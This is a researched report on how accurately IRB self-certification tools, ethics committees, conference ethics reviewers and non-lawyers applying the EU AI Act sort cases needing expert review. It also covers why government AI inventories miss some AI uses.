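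The University of Wisconsin-Madison lets project leads use an online tool to decide whether their projects need IRB review. According to *Self-certification Tool Formalizes Process to Decide Between QI and Research* (2017), a trade article, so many people had been asking the IRB this question that the requests took up a full-time reviewer. Gretchen Anding, an assistant director of the health sciences IRB, turned the questions that staff used to ask project leads into a decision tree. The university's lawyers agreed to it after several discussions, and the IRB released it in 2013.

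University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How to complete the Self-Certification Tool* lists seven questions, which in shortened form are:

1. Will the project test an experimental drug, device or biological product?
2. Did it receive funding as a study of human subjects?
3. Does it involve more than one site?
4. Is it a systematic investigation that aims to contribute to generalisable knowledge?
5. Will anyone publish or present the results outside the institution?
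6. Would the project happen even if the people running it gained nothing professionally?
7. Does it aim to improve or evaluate practice in a particular institution or programme?

Answering yes to any of the first four questions suggests that the project is research, as does answering no to either of the last two. The fifth question is less decisive, because staff may publish a quality-improvement project as long as they do not call it research. If no answer suggests research, the project lead prints a certificate to show to funders, journal editors or whoever holds the data. Otherwise, the project lead sees a message that the certificate is not valid and that the project probably needs IRB review.

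The guidance that goes with this message weakens it. It refers the project lead to a chart comparing research with quality improvement, and recommends contacting the IRB if the chart does not help them answer the questions "in a way that indicates the project is not research". A project lead could reasonably read this as an invitation to try again with different answers. The guidance does not suggest that the IRB learns of the first attempt, so a project that the tool correctly stopped could still become a missed case. The University of Wisconsin-Madison updated the tool in August 2026. Its announcement, *Updated QI/Program Evaluation Self-Certification Tool* (2026), described more help with each question but did not mention repeated attempts.

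The IRB judged the tool mainly by its effect on the IRB's workload. Submissions fell by 30% in the first year and by another 30% in the second, for a total fall of 51% if the second was 30% of what remained. These figures don't show whether the projects no longer submitted were all quality improvement or included some research studies.

Anding knew of a few cases in which project leads certified research as quality improvement, and another university office stopped them and sent them back to the IRB. Anding's team then looked for the question that had confused them and revised it. These errors surfaced only because the projects needed something from that other office. A nurse who studies patients on her own ward, without a grant or outside data, may need nothing from any other office, and the article gives no estimate of how many such projects went unnoticed.

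Other hospitals and colleges use a checklist from *An Instrument to Differentiate between Clinical Research and Quality Improvement* (Ogrinc, Nelson and colleagues, 2013). It is based on the federal definition of research, a set of publication guidelines and an ethical framework. After a panel of experts refined the draft, the developers tried it on past and new proposals to Dartmouth College's IRB to establish what they call content validity. This concerns whether a checklist covers the right features, not how often a nurse who fills it in reaches the IRB's answer. Ogrinc and colleagues offered the checklist as a way to prompt reflection and discussion, not to settle the matter.

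Hospitals that adapt the checklist can make it more formal. St. Joseph's Health's *QI vs Research Determination Checklist* (2020) has signature lines for an evaluator and for a faculty member or supervisor, so a second person at least sees the answers. Mercy College's *QI vs Research Checklist*, which appears to be another version, defines intent as the investigator's state of mind, and Wisconsin's tool also depends heavily on intent. To verify an answer about intent, an IRB would have to rely largely on the project lead's own account, so even the reference judgement could repeat the project lead's mistake.

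Few developers of tools for distinguishing research from quality improvement have tested them. Carter, Usseglio and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiating research and quality improvement activities*, reviewed 140 sources and found 13 tools that met their criteria. Five of the sources described how the tool was developed, and one reported a test of it. When Carter and colleagues applied the tools to a project of their own, they had trouble getting an answer, because most of the tools treat research and quality improvement as separate activities and real projects can be both. *Modernizing the Institutional Review Board Process for Implementation Science* adds that the checklists are not standardised, and that an IRB may still decide a project is research after a checklist has classed it as quality improvement.

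Tests may be lacking partly because many institutions were focused on reducing unnecessary reviews. *Protecting Against Unintended Risk From Student Quality Improvement Projects in Health Care* describes two decades of complaints about IRBs applying research rules to ordinary improvement work, and calls "just in case" reviews an unnecessary burden. An IRB can count these false alarms among the projects submitted to it.

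## How often do ethics boards and other trained reviewers misclassify studies?

The wizard pilot scored investigators against IRB decisions, so its results depend on how often IRBs classify studies correctly. Hall, Feske and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards*, checked this for 313 IRB-approved protocols. They used OHRP's decision charts, which turn the federal regulations into a series of questions, to work out the right level of review for each protocol, and compared it with the level the IRB had chosen.

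| Level the IRB chose | Protocols | Agreement with the charts | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full board | 140 | 97.8% | 3 |
| Expedited | 113 | 93.8% | 7 |
| Exempt | 60 | 75% | 15 |

Exempt protocols made up 19% of the sample but 15 of the 25 disagreements. The errors in that group were also more serious. Ten of the 60 exempt protocols needed a review that they did not get, six of them an expedited review and four a full-board review. The other five disagreements were presumably over projects that did not count as human-subjects research, in which case the mistake made no practical difference. The three disagreements over full-board protocols can only be studies that got more review than they needed, because no level is stricter than the full board.

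Ten of the 60 cleared protocols were missed cases, a false omission rate of 16.7%. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 28%. Four protocols needed the full board, a rate of 6.7%, with an interval from about 3% to 16%. Hall and colleagues point out that starting non-exempt research without IRB approval is serious noncompliance, and conclude that exempt protocols need more scrutiny.

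The 16.7% rate among IRB-approved protocols is no lower than DeLussey's rough estimate that 10% of the studies investigators submit as exempt do not qualify. That is surprising, because her estimate describes submissions the IRB has not yet checked. The two figures come from different institutions and the confidence interval for the 16.7% includes 10%, so they don't show that IRBs increase the error rate. But they also aren't evidence that trained reviewers catch most of the errors.

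Some of the ten may have been mistakes by the people applying the charts. Suppose they recognised 90% of the exempt protocols that needed review and wrongly marked 5% of the others, the same error rates as in the earlier example of imperfect experts. The actual false omission rate would then be about 14%, or roughly eight protocols in 60. Mistakes would explain all ten only if they had wrongly marked one in six correctly exempted protocols.

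### Why the study gives no sensitivity

In the same table, the IRBs reviewed 253 protocols and missed 10. If all 253 needed review, sensitivity would be 253 / 263, or 96%, but that figure holds only for an IRB that exempts 19% of its protocols, as in the sample. The next table applies the same false omission rate to 1,000 protocols at IRBs that exempt different shares, again assuming that every reviewed protocol needed review.

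| Exempted | Missed cases among them | Reviewed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 20 | 880 | 98% |
| 300 | 50 | 700 | 93% |
| 600 | 100 | 400 | 80% |

An IRB that exempts more studies at the same false omission rate misses more of the studies that need review. All these figures would also be too high for the whole system, because a sample of approved protocols leaves out studies that never reached an IRB.

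For the same reason, the 16.7% rate does not apply to an AI intake form. The hospital's form in the earlier example cleared 865 of 1,000 projects. At a false omission rate of 16.7%, it would have missed 144 high-risk projects, but only 50 of the 1,000 were high-risk. The rate can be that high among exempt protocols only because studies needing review are much more common among research protocols than high-risk uses are among the hospital's projects.

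### Several IRBs, one study

The IRBs of several hospitals may each classify the same protocol, and comparing their decisions shows how far trained reviewers agree. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) followed a study in which nurses at 14 US hospitals noted on pocket cards whatever went wrong in their routine work. Twelve hospitals approved the study through expedited review and two through full board review, and none exempted it.

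The hospitals all agreed that the study needed review and disagreed only about how much. But their decisions were not fully independent. The coordinating centre in San Antonio sent every hospital a completed template based on an application that its own IRB had already approved by expedited review, and one hospital relied on that IRB's approval. Patel and colleagues think the templates helped produce the similar results.

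IRBs disagreed about whether a study of safety risks in heart surgery needed review at all. Researchers visited five hospitals for two days each to watch operations and interview staff. Thompson, Kass and colleagues (2012) report in *Variation in local institutional review board evaluations* that the decisions ranged from exemption to full committee review, with spoken consent required from patients and staff. Approval took between six weeks and six months. Under the federal rules, either the IRB that exempted the study missed a case or the full committee raised a false alarm, though a hospital may choose to be stricter than those rules.

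In the largest comparison, Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) ran an observational study, designed to qualify for expedited review, at 43 primary care clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

| Decision | Sites |
|---|---|
| Exempted the study | 1 |
| Gave it expedited review | 10 |
| Required full board review | 31 |
| Rejected it as too risky | 1 |

If the researchers classified their own study correctly, only 10 of the 43 sites (23%) handled it at the right level, one was too lenient in exempting it, and 32 were stricter than necessary. But the researchers were also the applicants and had an interest in quick approval, so their judgement is a weaker reference than an independent one. The regulations also permit full board review of a study that qualifies for expedited review.

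The extra caution did not clearly protect anyone. Staff spent about 4,680 hours over 19 months on the approvals alone, and the median site took 286 days. About three-quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, mostly for changes to the wording of the consent form, and only 12% required any change of procedure or substance. Twelve sites asked for provisions that directly increased the risk to participants, and two of them insisted. A compliance office that treats false alarms as harmless should expect some of the same problems.

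These IRBs look much stricter than those in Hall and colleagues' sample, where at most 10 of 253 reviewed protocols got more review than the charts required. But the 43 sites made their decisions between 2002 and 2004 and all reviewed the same study, which may have been unusually divisive, so the contrast may be weak evidence about IRBs in general. The two results are compatible, because an IRB can be too strict with most of the studies it reviews and still exempt some that it should have reviewed.

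Patel and colleagues describe a large Michigan study that introduced better practices to prevent bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that deliver drugs into large veins. The Johns Hopkins IRB exempted it, but after the results came out, OHRP indicated that Johns Hopkins and the hospitals should have obtained full IRB approval and patients' consent before starting. The case became a standard example in the debate over where quality improvement ends and research begins, so it is poor evidence of how often IRBs misclassify ordinary studies.

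### Blind tests of UK committees

Committees in the United Kingdom have taken part in more controlled comparisons. These tested whether a committee would approve a study, a later decision than whether the study needs review, but they show how much a decision can depend on which committee makes it.

Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, sent the same protocol to 12 committees. The trial would compare two common practices, continuing or withholding milk feeds while premature babies receive blood transfusions. Babies would take part unless their parents objected. The committees had agreed in advance to join such an exercise, but their members did not know which application belonged to it. One committee rejected the trial without any correspondence, and the researchers sent standardised written answers to the other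 11. Nine committees approved the trial, and three rejected it because they considered the opt-out consent invalid.

*Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) compared that result with two exercises run by the Health Research Authority, which oversees the committees in England. The committees knew these were exercises and could not question the researchers. Their favourable votes were all provisional, meaning the researchers would have had to make changes before final approval. The last column below shows the chance that two committees picked at random would have reached opposite verdicts.

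| Study | Committees | Favourable or provisional | Unfavourable | Chance that two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 9 | 6 | 51% |
| Sleep boxes for babies who share a parent's bed | 20 | 15 | 5 | 39% |
| Feeding during transfusions | 12 | 9 | 3 | 41% |

Each study had a feature likely to divide people, such as alternative medicine or default enrolment, so committees probably agree more often about routine applications.

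Their reasons varied even more than their verdicts. Trace and Kolstoe sorted the comments on the herbal medicine trial into 130 themes, and only eight themes appeared in the comments of more than half of the committees. Many of the rest concerned the wording of information sheets. For each committee, Trace and Kolstoe also calculated the share of its themes that most other committees had raised. The average was 23% for the herbal medicine trial, 35% for the sleep boxes and 32% for the feeding trial, so two committees can reach the same verdict for largely different reasons. A low share does not prove that committees overlooked serious risks, because the measure gives a missing comma in a leaflet the same weight as a danger to infants.

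### Scientists who flag ethical concerns

At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research in the US, panels of scientists who are not ethics specialists review grant applications and raise concerns for others to check. According to NIH's *Human Subjects in Peer Review*, they assess whether the applicant has correctly stated if the project involves human subjects, and whether the plan to protect those people is adequate. Applications must describe the risks, the protections, the potential benefits and the importance of the expected knowledge, so the scientists have much more information than a purchasing officer who reads a sales brochure.

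Before February 2018, NIH had to resolve any concern about human subjects before awarding a grant, and a central NIH office took part in the process. Klugman writes in *Insider Report* that NIH then withdrew that office, reasoning that the IRB is responsible for approving protocols. After the change, NIH could award a grant with a concern unresolved if the terms restricted the research on human subjects, and its programme staff could still contact applicants. Klugman objects that a scientist on the panel may have expertise the IRB lacks and notice something it would miss. A source also told him that NIH had no plan to inform IRBs of the change, so an IRB might learn of an open concern only by reading the terms of the award.

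NIH nevertheless seems to have followed up most concerns. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2021), the watchdog of NIH's parent department, examined grants from six NIH institutes and centres in fiscal year 2018, which included months before and after the change. For all but one application, NIH had followed up the panels' concerns about human subjects and animals before funding. This follow-up corresponds to the last stage of the hospital example, where a lawyer reads the escalated form before the hospital signs the contract.

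A concern that was followed up may have been a real fault that the applicant had to correct, or a misunderstanding that a short reply cleared up. The follow-up rate does not measure the panels' positive predictive value, which would be the share of concerns that staff upheld, or their sensitivity.

### Scoring a screener against fallible experts

Old review decisions can be wrong, so an organisation that wants to test its screeners against them should have experts judge the cleared cases afresh, without seeing the original decision. Ten of Hall and colleagues' 60 exempt protocols needed review. If a researcher treated all 60 exemptions as correct, a screener who cleared everything would get a perfect score, and one who escalated exactly those ten would appear to have raised ten false alarms. The wizard pilot has the same weakness, since some of its matches may have been studies that both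 the investigator and the IRB wrongly considered exempt.

Overcautious experts make screeners look less accurate than they are. If a lawyer marks every project that mentions personnel as needing review, a screener who correctly clears a staff holiday calendar is recorded as missing a case. If the experts give a reason for each verdict, others can see whether they applied the law, a stricter policy or only their own caution.

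An organisation can judge a screener's score by comparing it with how often two experts agree with each other on the same projects. If two lawyers agree on 85% of projects and the screener agrees with each of them on 83%, the screener does about as well as a second lawyer by that measure. The organisation should repeat the comparison using only the projects that at least one lawyer marked.

A panel can reduce random mistakes. If three experts each judge 85% of projects correctly and err independently, their majority is right about 94% of the time. But the three UK committees that rejected the feeding trial did so on the same principle, and adding more committees would only have given a more precise estimate of how many hold each view. If a hospital's lawyers similarly disagree on principle about whether interview schedulers need review, the hospital has to set a policy before it can fairly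 mark a purchasing officer's answer wrong.

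## How accurately do people without legal training classify AI systems?

Only one published experiment appears to have scored people without legal training on classifying AI systems under the AI Act, and it used the 2021 draft of the law. Hanif, Constantino and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, gave 16 people, nine of whom had no legal background, short descriptions of AI systems and asked them to choose a risk class for each. Participants worked first with only the text of the draft, and then with a decision tree.

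The experiment was partly a response to a 2023 white paper from the German initiative appliedAI, which reported that about 40% of companies' AI systems had no clear risk class. That figure is now mainly of historical interest because it is based on the draft Act. The final Act changed the list of high-risk uses and added the Article 6(3) filter.

The draft had four classes. It prohibited unacceptable-risk systems and put the heaviest duties on high-risk ones. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, mainly had to tell people they were dealing with AI, and everything else was minimal-risk. Hanif and colleagues wrote eight descriptions, most of them a single sentence. Four were "obvious" cases that the draft covers, and four were "non-obvious" ones that other researchers had called hard to classify.

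Each participant classified four cases without the tree and the other four with it. The researchers rotated the cases so that each case received eight answers with the tree and eight without it. Two legal experts helped design the tree. It had 20 questions, but nobody had to answer more than 12 to reach a result.

Hanif and colleagues scored accuracy only on the obvious cases, because the draft gave a correct answer for those. They report percentages but also list the cases each participant classified, so readers can work out the number of answers.

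| Group | Correct without the tree | Correct with the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Non-lawyers | 11 of 18 (61.1%) | 12 of 18 (66.7%) |
| Lawyers | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 11 of 14 (78.6%) |
| All | 21 of 32 (65.6%) | 23 of 32 (71.9%) |

Each group gained only one correct answer. Hanif and colleagues conclude that the tree is "practically useful" for both groups, but a gain that small can't support their conclusion. Even if all 18 answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the non-lawyers' 66.7% accuracy would run from about 44% to 84%.

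The comparison has two other weaknesses. Everyone used the tree second, after practising on four cases, so practice could explain some of any improvement. The answers in the two columns also come largely from different people. According to the published schedule, two of the lawyers gave eight of the 14 legal answers with the tree and none of the 14 without it. If those two knew the draft well, the lawyers' score with the tree would be higher even if the tree didn't help.

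The evidence on speed is a little stronger. Participants who did not know the draft took about 117 seconds per case without the tree and 75 seconds with it, and seven of the eight were faster with it. Those who knew the draft slowed down from 74 to 132 seconds, apparently because they had been classifying by intuition and the tree made them work through the questions. Practice may explain part of the first group's speedup, but it can't explain why the second group slowed down.

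These non-lawyers were also better prepared than most screeners. All of them worked in AI-related fields, such as cybersecurity, medical AI and the ethics of autonomous vehicles, and they had the relevant articles of the draft to read beforehand. A hospital's purchasing officer would probably do worse on the same descriptions. However, several participants complained that the descriptions left out the system's purpose, data or technical details, which the officer could ask the vendor about.

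### How many of the errors were missed cases?

A score across four classes counts every wrong answer equally. But if a hospital escalates anything that looks high-risk or prohibited, many wrong answers do no harm. A screener who labels a high-risk system as prohibited still sends it to a lawyer, and one who labels a minimal-risk spam filter as limited-risk still clears it. The harmful error is putting a high-risk or prohibited system in one of the two lower classes.

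The lead researcher's master's thesis, *Enhancing AI Systems Classification Framework* (Hanif, 2023), reports results for each obvious case, so these errors can be separated. Those results convert into the following counts.

| Obvious case | Correct class | Correct without the tree | Correct with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification of political protesters | Unacceptable | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
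| Recognition of patients' emotions | High | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Automatic conversation in place of a human | Limited | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Filtering of unwanted email | Minimal | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

All of the improvement came from the two systems that did not need review. For each of the two that did, participants gave one fewer correct answer with the tree. A difference of one answer means little, but the table contains no evidence that the tree helped anyone recognise a high-risk system.

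Nearly half of the participants who used the tree put the emotion-recognition system in the limited-risk class. They reasoned that a system designed to help patients would not seriously breach anyone's rights. The tree made this mistake more likely, because its first question was whether the system could significantly harm fundamental rights and EU values. Answering that question required the kind of legal judgement that the tree was supposed to make unnecessary. Participants who answered no apparently skipped the questions about high-risk uses and went straight to one about interaction with people.

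Hanif also reports that non-lawyers' correct answers on this case fell from 75% to 20% with the tree, while lawyers' rose from 25% to 67%. Those percentages imply group sizes that do not match the published schedule, so the split between lawyers and non-lawyers is unreliable. The combined counts, four of eight correct without the tree and three of eight with it, fit the overall scores.

The thesis also gives enough detail to score the experiment as an escalation screen. For each class, it reports what share of the answers naming that class were correct. For example, without the tree, participants correctly called the protester system prohibited eight times. Two-thirds of all "prohibited" answers were correct, so participants gave that answer 12 times in total. The same calculation for the other classes, together with Hanif's description of the errors, narrows down which classes the wrong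 answers could have named. Sixteen of the 32 answers in each column concerned systems that needed review.

| | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that would escalate the system | 20 of 32 | 14 of 32 |
| Missed cases | 1 to 3 of 16 | 3 to 5 of 16 |
| False alarms | 5 to 7 of 16 | 1 to 3 of 16 |
| Sensitivity | 81% to 94% | 69% to 81% |
| Specificity | 56% to 69% | 81% to 94% |

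Accuracy across the four classes rose from 65.6% to 71.9% with the tree, but the number of missed cases stayed the same at best and may have gone up. The tree seems to have made participants more lenient, which removed false alarms over the chatbot and the spam filter. A compliance office that looked only at overall accuracy would have adopted a screen that was probably worse at catching high-risk uses.

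The sensitivity figures are too weak to apply to a real organisation because they combine lawyers with non-lawyers and rest on two systems, one of which almost everybody identified correctly. The choice of cases also affects the other measures. With the tree, three to five of the 18 answers that cleared a system were wrong, a false omission rate of 17% to 28%, but half of the answers in this test concerned systems that needed review. That share is probably lower in practice. appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business Safe Bets* used a language model to classify the riskiest use case of each of 628 German AI startups, and found about a quarter likely to be high-risk. A hospital that buys mostly office software would presumably have an even lower base rate.

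### Disagreement on the harder cases

Hanif and colleagues measured agreement among participants with Krippendorff's alpha, but did not score the non-obvious cases for accuracy. When participants used the tree, agreement on the obvious cases rose among non-lawyers and fell among lawyers. Agreement on the non-obvious cases fell in both groups, and was slightly below the level expected by chance among non-lawyers.

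| Group | Obvious, without the tree | Obvious, with the tree | Non-obvious, without the tree | Non-obvious, with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lawyers | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.16 | −0.03 |
| Lawyers | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| All | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Some of this disagreement would not change whether a case is escalated. Participants using the tree disagreed about whether a tool that predicts reoffending was prohibited or high-risk, but a lawyer should see it in either case. They also disagreed about whether speech transcription was limited-risk or minimal-risk, neither of which would trigger escalation.

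The dispute over social robots for children with autism is more worrying. These robots record children's behaviour to assist treatment. Some participants thought they should be prohibited because the children are vulnerable, while others put them in the limited-risk class because the benefits seemed to outweigh the harm. As with the patients' emotions, some participants judged the system safer than others did because its purpose was therapeutic. Hospital staff might be especially prone to this error, since most of the tools they propose are meant to help patients.

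People also differ in how strict they are. Several participants with a background in ethics tended to call every system prohibited. Legal training does not seem to remove such leanings. In *AIReg-Bench*, six legal experts rated compliance with the AI Act, and two of them leaned strongly in opposite directions. Leaving those two out raised agreement (alpha) from 0.651 to 0.786. If a hospital tested its form on only a few screeners, one unusually strict or lenient person could change the result considerably.

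More information might settle some disputes, but not all. The five AI ethics experts recruited by Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues had the system's documentation, which is more than a purchasing officer with a sales brochure would have, but they still gave three different answers about the medical scanning tool. Two of them commented that the documentation alone did not support applying the rule on biometric categorisation that had decided the tool's class.

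### Practitioners who classify their own systems

Schnitzer and colleagues studied people in a more realistic position, using a web tool based on the final Act. They presented the work at a 2025 conference and posted it in 2026. All 78 participants worked for one company with more than 100,000 employees. The tool's questions covered, in order, the Act's scope and its definition of AI, prohibited practices, both routes into the high-risk category, the Article 6(3) filter, profiling and transparency duties.

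In the first phase, 11 employees, most with a background in data science or engineering, each classified a real system from their own work. The systems included a cybersecurity chatbot and software that monitors train cameras for fights. Each employee shared their screen with at least two researchers, who noted where the employee hesitated or went wrong.

They often struggled with the Act's terms:

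- **"AI system".** Some could not tell whether their product met the definition at all. Anyone who wrongly decides that it doesn't will leave the screen at the start, however risky the product is.
- **"Safety component".** The AI Act and the EU's machinery rules define this term differently. An engineer who knows the machinery definition could therefore give a wrong answer with complete confidence.
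- **"Direct interaction with natural persons" and "synthetically generated content".** These terms decide transparency duties, so mistakes about them are less likely to hide a high-risk use.

The question about product safety law was even harder, because participants had to know whether any of 20 EU laws covered their product and whether that law required a third-party conformity assessment. Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that this is far more than most practitioners can be expected to know.

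Participants probably both raised false alarms and missed cases. Several misclassified a system because, when they reached the list of prohibited practices, they considered how someone might misuse it instead of what it was intended to do. This would tend to produce false alarms. Participants who were unsure about an answer sometimes continued with one that might be wrong, which could produce either kind of error.

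In the second phase, 67 other employees used the tool without an observer. Twenty-one of them (31%) said they had difficulty with particular questions, and nine named the question about product safety law. They opened definitions and worked examples more often than other kinds of help.

Only six of the 67 users (9%) clicked for an expert's contact details, although users rated access to an expert more highly than anything else in the survey. Opinions on expert access were more divided than the top rating suggests, and Schnitzer and colleagues think people value an expert only when they need one. But 21 people reported difficulty, so at least 15 of them did not look up the expert. Some may have solved the problem with an example or asked a colleague. Even so, a hospital should not assume that a confused screener will call the compliance office.

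The study measured behaviour and confidence, not accuracy. No experts independently classified the 67 systems, so nobody knows whether the people who opened the examples made fewer mistakes, or whether the 46 who reported no difficulty classified their systems correctly. After the first phase, half of those who answered the question about confidence felt confident using the tool on their own, and some of them had received help from the observers.

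The Commission's draft guidelines now include more of the examples that participants wanted, but no study appears to have tested whether non-lawyers classify systems more accurately with them.

### Ethics flags at AI conferences

AI conferences provide much more data on first screens. Researchers who review a paper's technical quality can also flag it for ethics reviewers to examine if they think it raises an ethical problem. Like the purchasing officer, these technical reviewers specialize in something else but have to notice when a case needs an expert. They have some advantages over him, because they read the whole paper and usually have nothing to gain from clearing it. They apply the conference's ethics guidelines, which are broader and vaguer than a legal list of high-risk uses.

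The most informative figures come from the 2021 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 papers (2.9%) for ethics review. Nearly every paper had at least three reviewers, but only eight papers were flagged by more than one.

That year the conference also sent 882 papers to two separate committees to see how consistent their decisions were. One committee flagged 23 and the other 22, but they had only three papers in common. The committees agreed on 96% of the papers, mostly because neither flagged them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.11.

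Together the committees flagged 42 papers. If all 42 had real problems, one committee missed 19 of them and the other missed 20. If only 21 had real problems, including the three that both committees flagged, and each committee flagged nine of the other 18, then each missed nine of the 21, or 43%. The true rates could be higher, because neither calculation includes problems that both committees missed. They would be much lower only if most of the flags raised by just one committee were false alarms.

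Ethics reviewers rejected many flags at NeurIPS in 2021. Among the 202 flagged papers that received two ethics reviews, both reviewers found no issue in about 35%, and they disagreed about another 26%. Neither reviewer ticked "no issue" for the remaining 39% or so. The flags' positive predictive value was therefore between about 39% and 65%, depending on how the disputed papers are counted.

Results from other conferences are similar:

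- In the 2022 NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks, ethics reviewers confirmed problems in 31 of 81 flagged papers (38%), according to Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*. They considered 25 of these problems serious and four severe.
- At the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), ethics reviewers examined 154 of 262 flagged papers. ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences* records 24 with no real issue and 68 with minor ones. If those figures refer to the 154, about 40% had something more serious.

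Many false alarms had little to do with ethics. In 2021, some NeurIPS reviewers flagged papers because they disliked how the authors presented the results. In the 2022 main track, reviewers flagged 115 papers without choosing a category of concern, and the chairs found no apparent issue in 103 of them. *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* (Alikhani and Prabhakaran, 2024) reports that a large majority of flags in ACL's reviewing system came with no justification, or with an entry such as "None" or "No ethical concerns". Some reviewers may have misunderstood the form.

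Other flags were false alarms only by the conference's own standard. Alikhani and Prabhakaran say it is a misconception that every paper on a high-stakes field, such as automated grading or predicting criminality, needs a full ethics review. They advise reviewers not to flag such a paper if its authors have taken the right precautions. Under the AI Act, grading students is a listed use, and a company selling a grading system could not take it out of the high-risk category merely by taking precautions. A hospital that copied the conference's advice into its intake form would teach screeners to clear cases that a lawyer should see.

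Missed papers are harder to count. Late in the 2021 process, the NeurIPS chairs searched submissions for withdrawn datasets, surveillance and the generation of faces or voices, and found papers with ethical problems that no reviewer had flagged. The 2022 chairs did the same and also found some. Neither report gives the number, and a keyword search finds only the kinds of problems someone thought to search for. The chairs of ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, also discussed unflagged concerns when they met in 2023, but gave no count.

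A flag did not always lead to a full ethics review either. The ICLR chairs went through 190 flagged papers in 2023 and referred some to the ethics committee, which reviewed at least 20 in detail. ACL's 2024 meeting had 391 flags and 56 reviews. Some of the flags that did not lead to a review were no doubt spurious, and conferences have little reason to review a paper they will reject anyway. At NAACL 2021, a related conference on language technology, the ethics chairs also removed spurious flags before the full review. This second screening can miss more cases unless someone checks the discarded flags.

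Changes in the flag rate are weak evidence about accuracy. NeurIPS (2023) reports that reviewers flagged 11% of papers in the datasets track that year, compared with 25% in 2022. The 2022 figure is preliminary, and Luccioni and colleagues' count would make it 18%. The organisers took the fall as a sign that researchers were paying more attention to ethics, but the rate would also have fallen if reviewers had overlooked more problems or raised fewer false alarms.

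In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found from public reviews that the number of ethics flags at ICLR grew from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. They read 25 review histories in full, and in most of them only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. Detection therefore still seems to depend heavily on which reviewers a paper gets.

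Nishi and colleagues also followed 446 flagged papers that appeared elsewhere after ICLR rejected them or their authors withdrew them. In 83% of these papers, the authors had not addressed the concern or had changed only how they wrote about it. The next conference's reviewers usually do not know about the earlier flag, so they would have to notice the problem themselves. In the NeurIPS experiment, the second committee flagged only three of the 23 papers that the first had flagged. A hospital has the same weakness if its compliance office rejects a tool for one ward and another ward later submits it on a new form to a different screener.

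## Why do some high-risk AI uses never reach the screen?

A hospital's compliance office sees only the projects that somebody enters on the intake form, whereas conference reviewers see every submitted paper. The earlier hospital example assumed that 80% of high-risk projects are entered. To measure the actual share, an organisation would need a complete list of the AI it uses, and auditors have repeatedly found governments without one. However, their reports and a few studies of public purchasing show how AI uses go unreported.

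### Nobody thinks of the tool as AI

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) pays a company called ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities. ID.me uses AI for this, including biometric technology, but the officials in charge did not know, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. IRS purchasing officials explained that contracts describe the result the agency wants, not the technology used to produce it. A buyer could therefore read the whole contract and see no reason to open an AI form. The omission mattered because federal rules presume that biometric identification needs stricter risk management, according to the news site FedScoop.

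The IRS's AI inventory also left out several AI tools that its criminal investigators had for gathering online information about their cases. Officials responsible for the missing entries knew that the IRS had a process for overseeing AI, but not that it covered AI supplied by contractors. The investigators added that they might have left some tools out on purpose, to keep sensitive information inside law enforcement.

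Officials at the Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small firms, believed between 2021 and 2023 that they had no AI uses to report, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* (2026). But the agency had used a machine-learning tool to detect fraud since at least 2021, FedScoop reports.

An official definition of AI does not necessarily help agencies decide which tools to report. New York State asks its agencies to report machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions and directly affect the public. In *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026), policy analyst Clara Langevin points out that a tool for ranking permit applications or flagging cases for investigation can look like internal office software, although it affects the people whose applications or cases it ranks or flags. Two agencies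 with the same tool could reasonably disagree about whether to report it.

### AI arrives in software the organisation already has

Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities who worked on technology purchasing or oversight. Six of them described struggling to switch off AI features that vendors had added to software their cities depended on. The cities had already bought the software, so the new features did not trigger another purchasing review. One city was uncomfortable with Zoom's AI notetaker, so it stopped paying for Zoom, but it is harder for a city to drop its main office software.

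AI can also be added partway through a purchase. *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024) describes a government purchase that began without AI and later gained an AI component that could affect decisions on claims. Nobody had considered it at the start, and the purchasing process had no step for going back to review it.

US reporting rules make off-the-shelf commercial AI harder to see. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies need only certify that they have certain common uses of it, without listing each one, unless the use is high-impact. This avoids many unnecessary entries for tools such as writing aids. But staff must recognise a use as high-impact before it gets its own entry, so a use they misjudge stays off the list, where a colleague might have noticed the mistake.

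### The tool is cheap, or only a pilot

Many cities let employees use a government purchasing card to buy things below a set price without asking the purchasing department. A procurement director told Johnson and colleagues that these thresholds use price to measure risk. Price is a reasonable guide to how much public money a city could waste, but a poor guide to how an AI system could harm people. Palantir, a data-analysis company, gave New Orleans its predictive policing software for free. In another city, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its vendor.

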